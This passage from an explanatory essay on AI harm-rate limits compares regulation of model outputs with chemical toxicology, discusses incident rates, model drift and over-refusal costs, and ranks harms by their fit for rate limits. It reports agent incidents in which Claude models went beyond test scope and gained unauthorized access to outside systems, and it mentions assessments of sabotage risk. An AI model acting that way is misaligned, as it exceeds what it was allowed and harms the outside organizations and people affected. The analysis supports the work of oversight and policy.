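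In 2026, developers and testers disclosed several incidents involving agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One partner had built all the tests, so the failures were also correlated.

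Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

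The rate of incidents depends almost entirely on what one divides by:

| Incidents | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 runs of the UK institute's test | about 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The lowest rate comes from 481 million records that include many non-security tests and training runs, so it is almost no help in predicting what an agent will do when it has a security task and an open connection. The highest rate is more relevant to that situation, but it comes from only 43 runs of one test with safeguards removed, and its 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

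The number of incidents was also uncertain at first. Anthropic's initial search missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which was found later. The company then screened all 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged ones, and found no other incident as severe. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were still trying to solve the exercises. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed another incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as patterns across the industry.

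Tasks would be a better unit than messages, as long as developers group them by what the agent can access. A developer could report unauthorized actions per 1,000 tasks separately for agents with no internet access, agents that can only read from the internet, and agents that can change outside systems. It could then set a stricter limit for each increase in access. Restricting access also reduces the damage an agent can do when it fails.

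### Models change within months

Benzene has not changed since 1978, so old studies of it remain useful. In an essay in Elicitation, Bogen accepts that the analogy is weak here, because AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can substantially change how safe one is. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues for four models that OpenAI released over about seven months.

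| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The first rate rose about fivefold, while the last fell by almost two-thirds. Someone who relied on an assessment of GPT-5 would have underestimated some harms from GPT-5.4 and overestimated others. A two-year study like the one that exposed mice to cumene would have outlasted all four models. Outside reviews can also be slow. For example, METR published its reviews of Anthropic's July models in October and November.

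However, developers can observe their products in use far sooner than toxicologists can observe chemicals. Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with real conversations from the second and third weeks after release, whereas public knowledge about PFAS took decades to catch up with their use. A developer that measures the rates again whenever it changes the model, its standing instructions or its tools can soon replace an out-of-date estimate.

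Weeks of public use without major incidents also made an outside reviewer, METR (2026), more confident when it assessed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR called the risk of a catastrophe very low but not negligible. Those weeks are only weak evidence about catastrophes, though they are good evidence about common failures. By the rule of three, six weeks without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above one every two weeks. The weeks would be stronger evidence if smaller incidents usually came before a catastrophe, but nobody knows whether they would.

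Fast observation helps less with injuries that develop slowly. Parikh and colleagues propose a 12-month study of teenagers and depression, which would probably span several models. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying a trait instead of a product. If they knew how relationship-seeking affects users, a developer could measure that trait in a new model and predict the effect before release, much as toxicologists compare a new chemical's structure with those of known carcinogens. The prediction would fail if the new model also differed in another trait that influenced the effect.

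None of this works well for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't see how people use the copies, withdraw them, or stop people from removing the safeguards.

### Outputs are also speech

Bogen also observes that limits on models that produce text and images affect free expression, unlike limits on industrial chemicals. Neighbors lose nothing when a factory emits less benzene, but when a model refuses more requests, a nurse may not get information about overdoses, or a novelist may not get help with a murder scene.

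These costs usually rise as a filter becomes stricter. In an invented example, the illustrative service can choose among three settings:

| Setting | Harmful outputs stopped a day | Harmless messages refused a day | Extra refusals for each extra harmful output stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Medium | 800 | 1 million | 3,300 |
| Strict | 950 | 10 million | 60,000 |

Refusing 60,000 harmless messages to prevent one insult would be hard to defend, but refusing that many might be worthwhile if it prevented one set of working instructions for a weapon. A developer who applied a single limit to all harmful outputs would be either too strict about insults or too lax about weapons.

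Medicines are a closer comparison than pollutants, because regulators accept some side effects in return for benefits. But the comparison does not settle who should define the harm. Officials can measure benzene without taking a political position, but to limit extremist or hateful outputs they would have to decide which opinions count as extremist or hateful. A government could use that power against its critics. The danger is smaller if governments set limits only for narrowly defined content that is already unlawful, and otherwise require companies to publish how they define harmful outputs and how often their systems produce them.

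Many countries ban some content, such as sexual images of children, in any quantity, and a company can't defend itself by showing that it produced only a few. Jackson and colleagues describe treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines as similarly treating some risks as intolerable at any level. They trace efforts to draw such lines for AI to a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU signed a statement and 16 developers signed a set of safety commitments.

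A measured rate is useful even for banned content. OpenAI's graders flagged 12.3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for sexual content involving minors. They applied OpenAI's policy rather than the law, so the figure does not show how many replies were illegal. A developer can still track the rate to check whether a fix worked, and investigate if it rises.

### Which harms suit a rate limit

A limit on the rate of harmful outputs works best when these outputs are common enough to count, each one does limited damage, and the people who receive them did not seek them. The table ranks the main kinds of harm by how well they suit such a limit, from best to worst.

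| Kind of harm | How well a rate limit suits it | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and false claims about completed work | Well | Checks of the grader |
| Insults and hateful content | Fairly well | Published definitions and a count of wrongful refusals |
| Bad advice to people in crisis, and emotional dependence | Partly | Separate rates for vulnerable users, and studies of injuries |
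| Unauthorized actions by agents | Partly, if counted per task | Limits on access, and an investigation of every serious incident |
| Help with fraud and other ordinary crimes | Poorly, if averaged over all traffic | The number of attempts needed for success, and estimates of how many people try |
| Content that the law forbids outright | Only as an alarm | A complete ban, and action on every confirmed case |
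| Help with mass-casualty weapons, and loss of human control | Hardly at all | Tests of dangerous abilities, independent barriers and outside review |

One topic can fall into several rows. A reply about mixing cleaning products could be an innocent mistake, help for a poisoner or, in an extreme case, a step towards a weapon. Before testing begins, the developer should therefore write down how it will classify such replies. Otherwise it could move an awkward result to a row with a more lenient standard.
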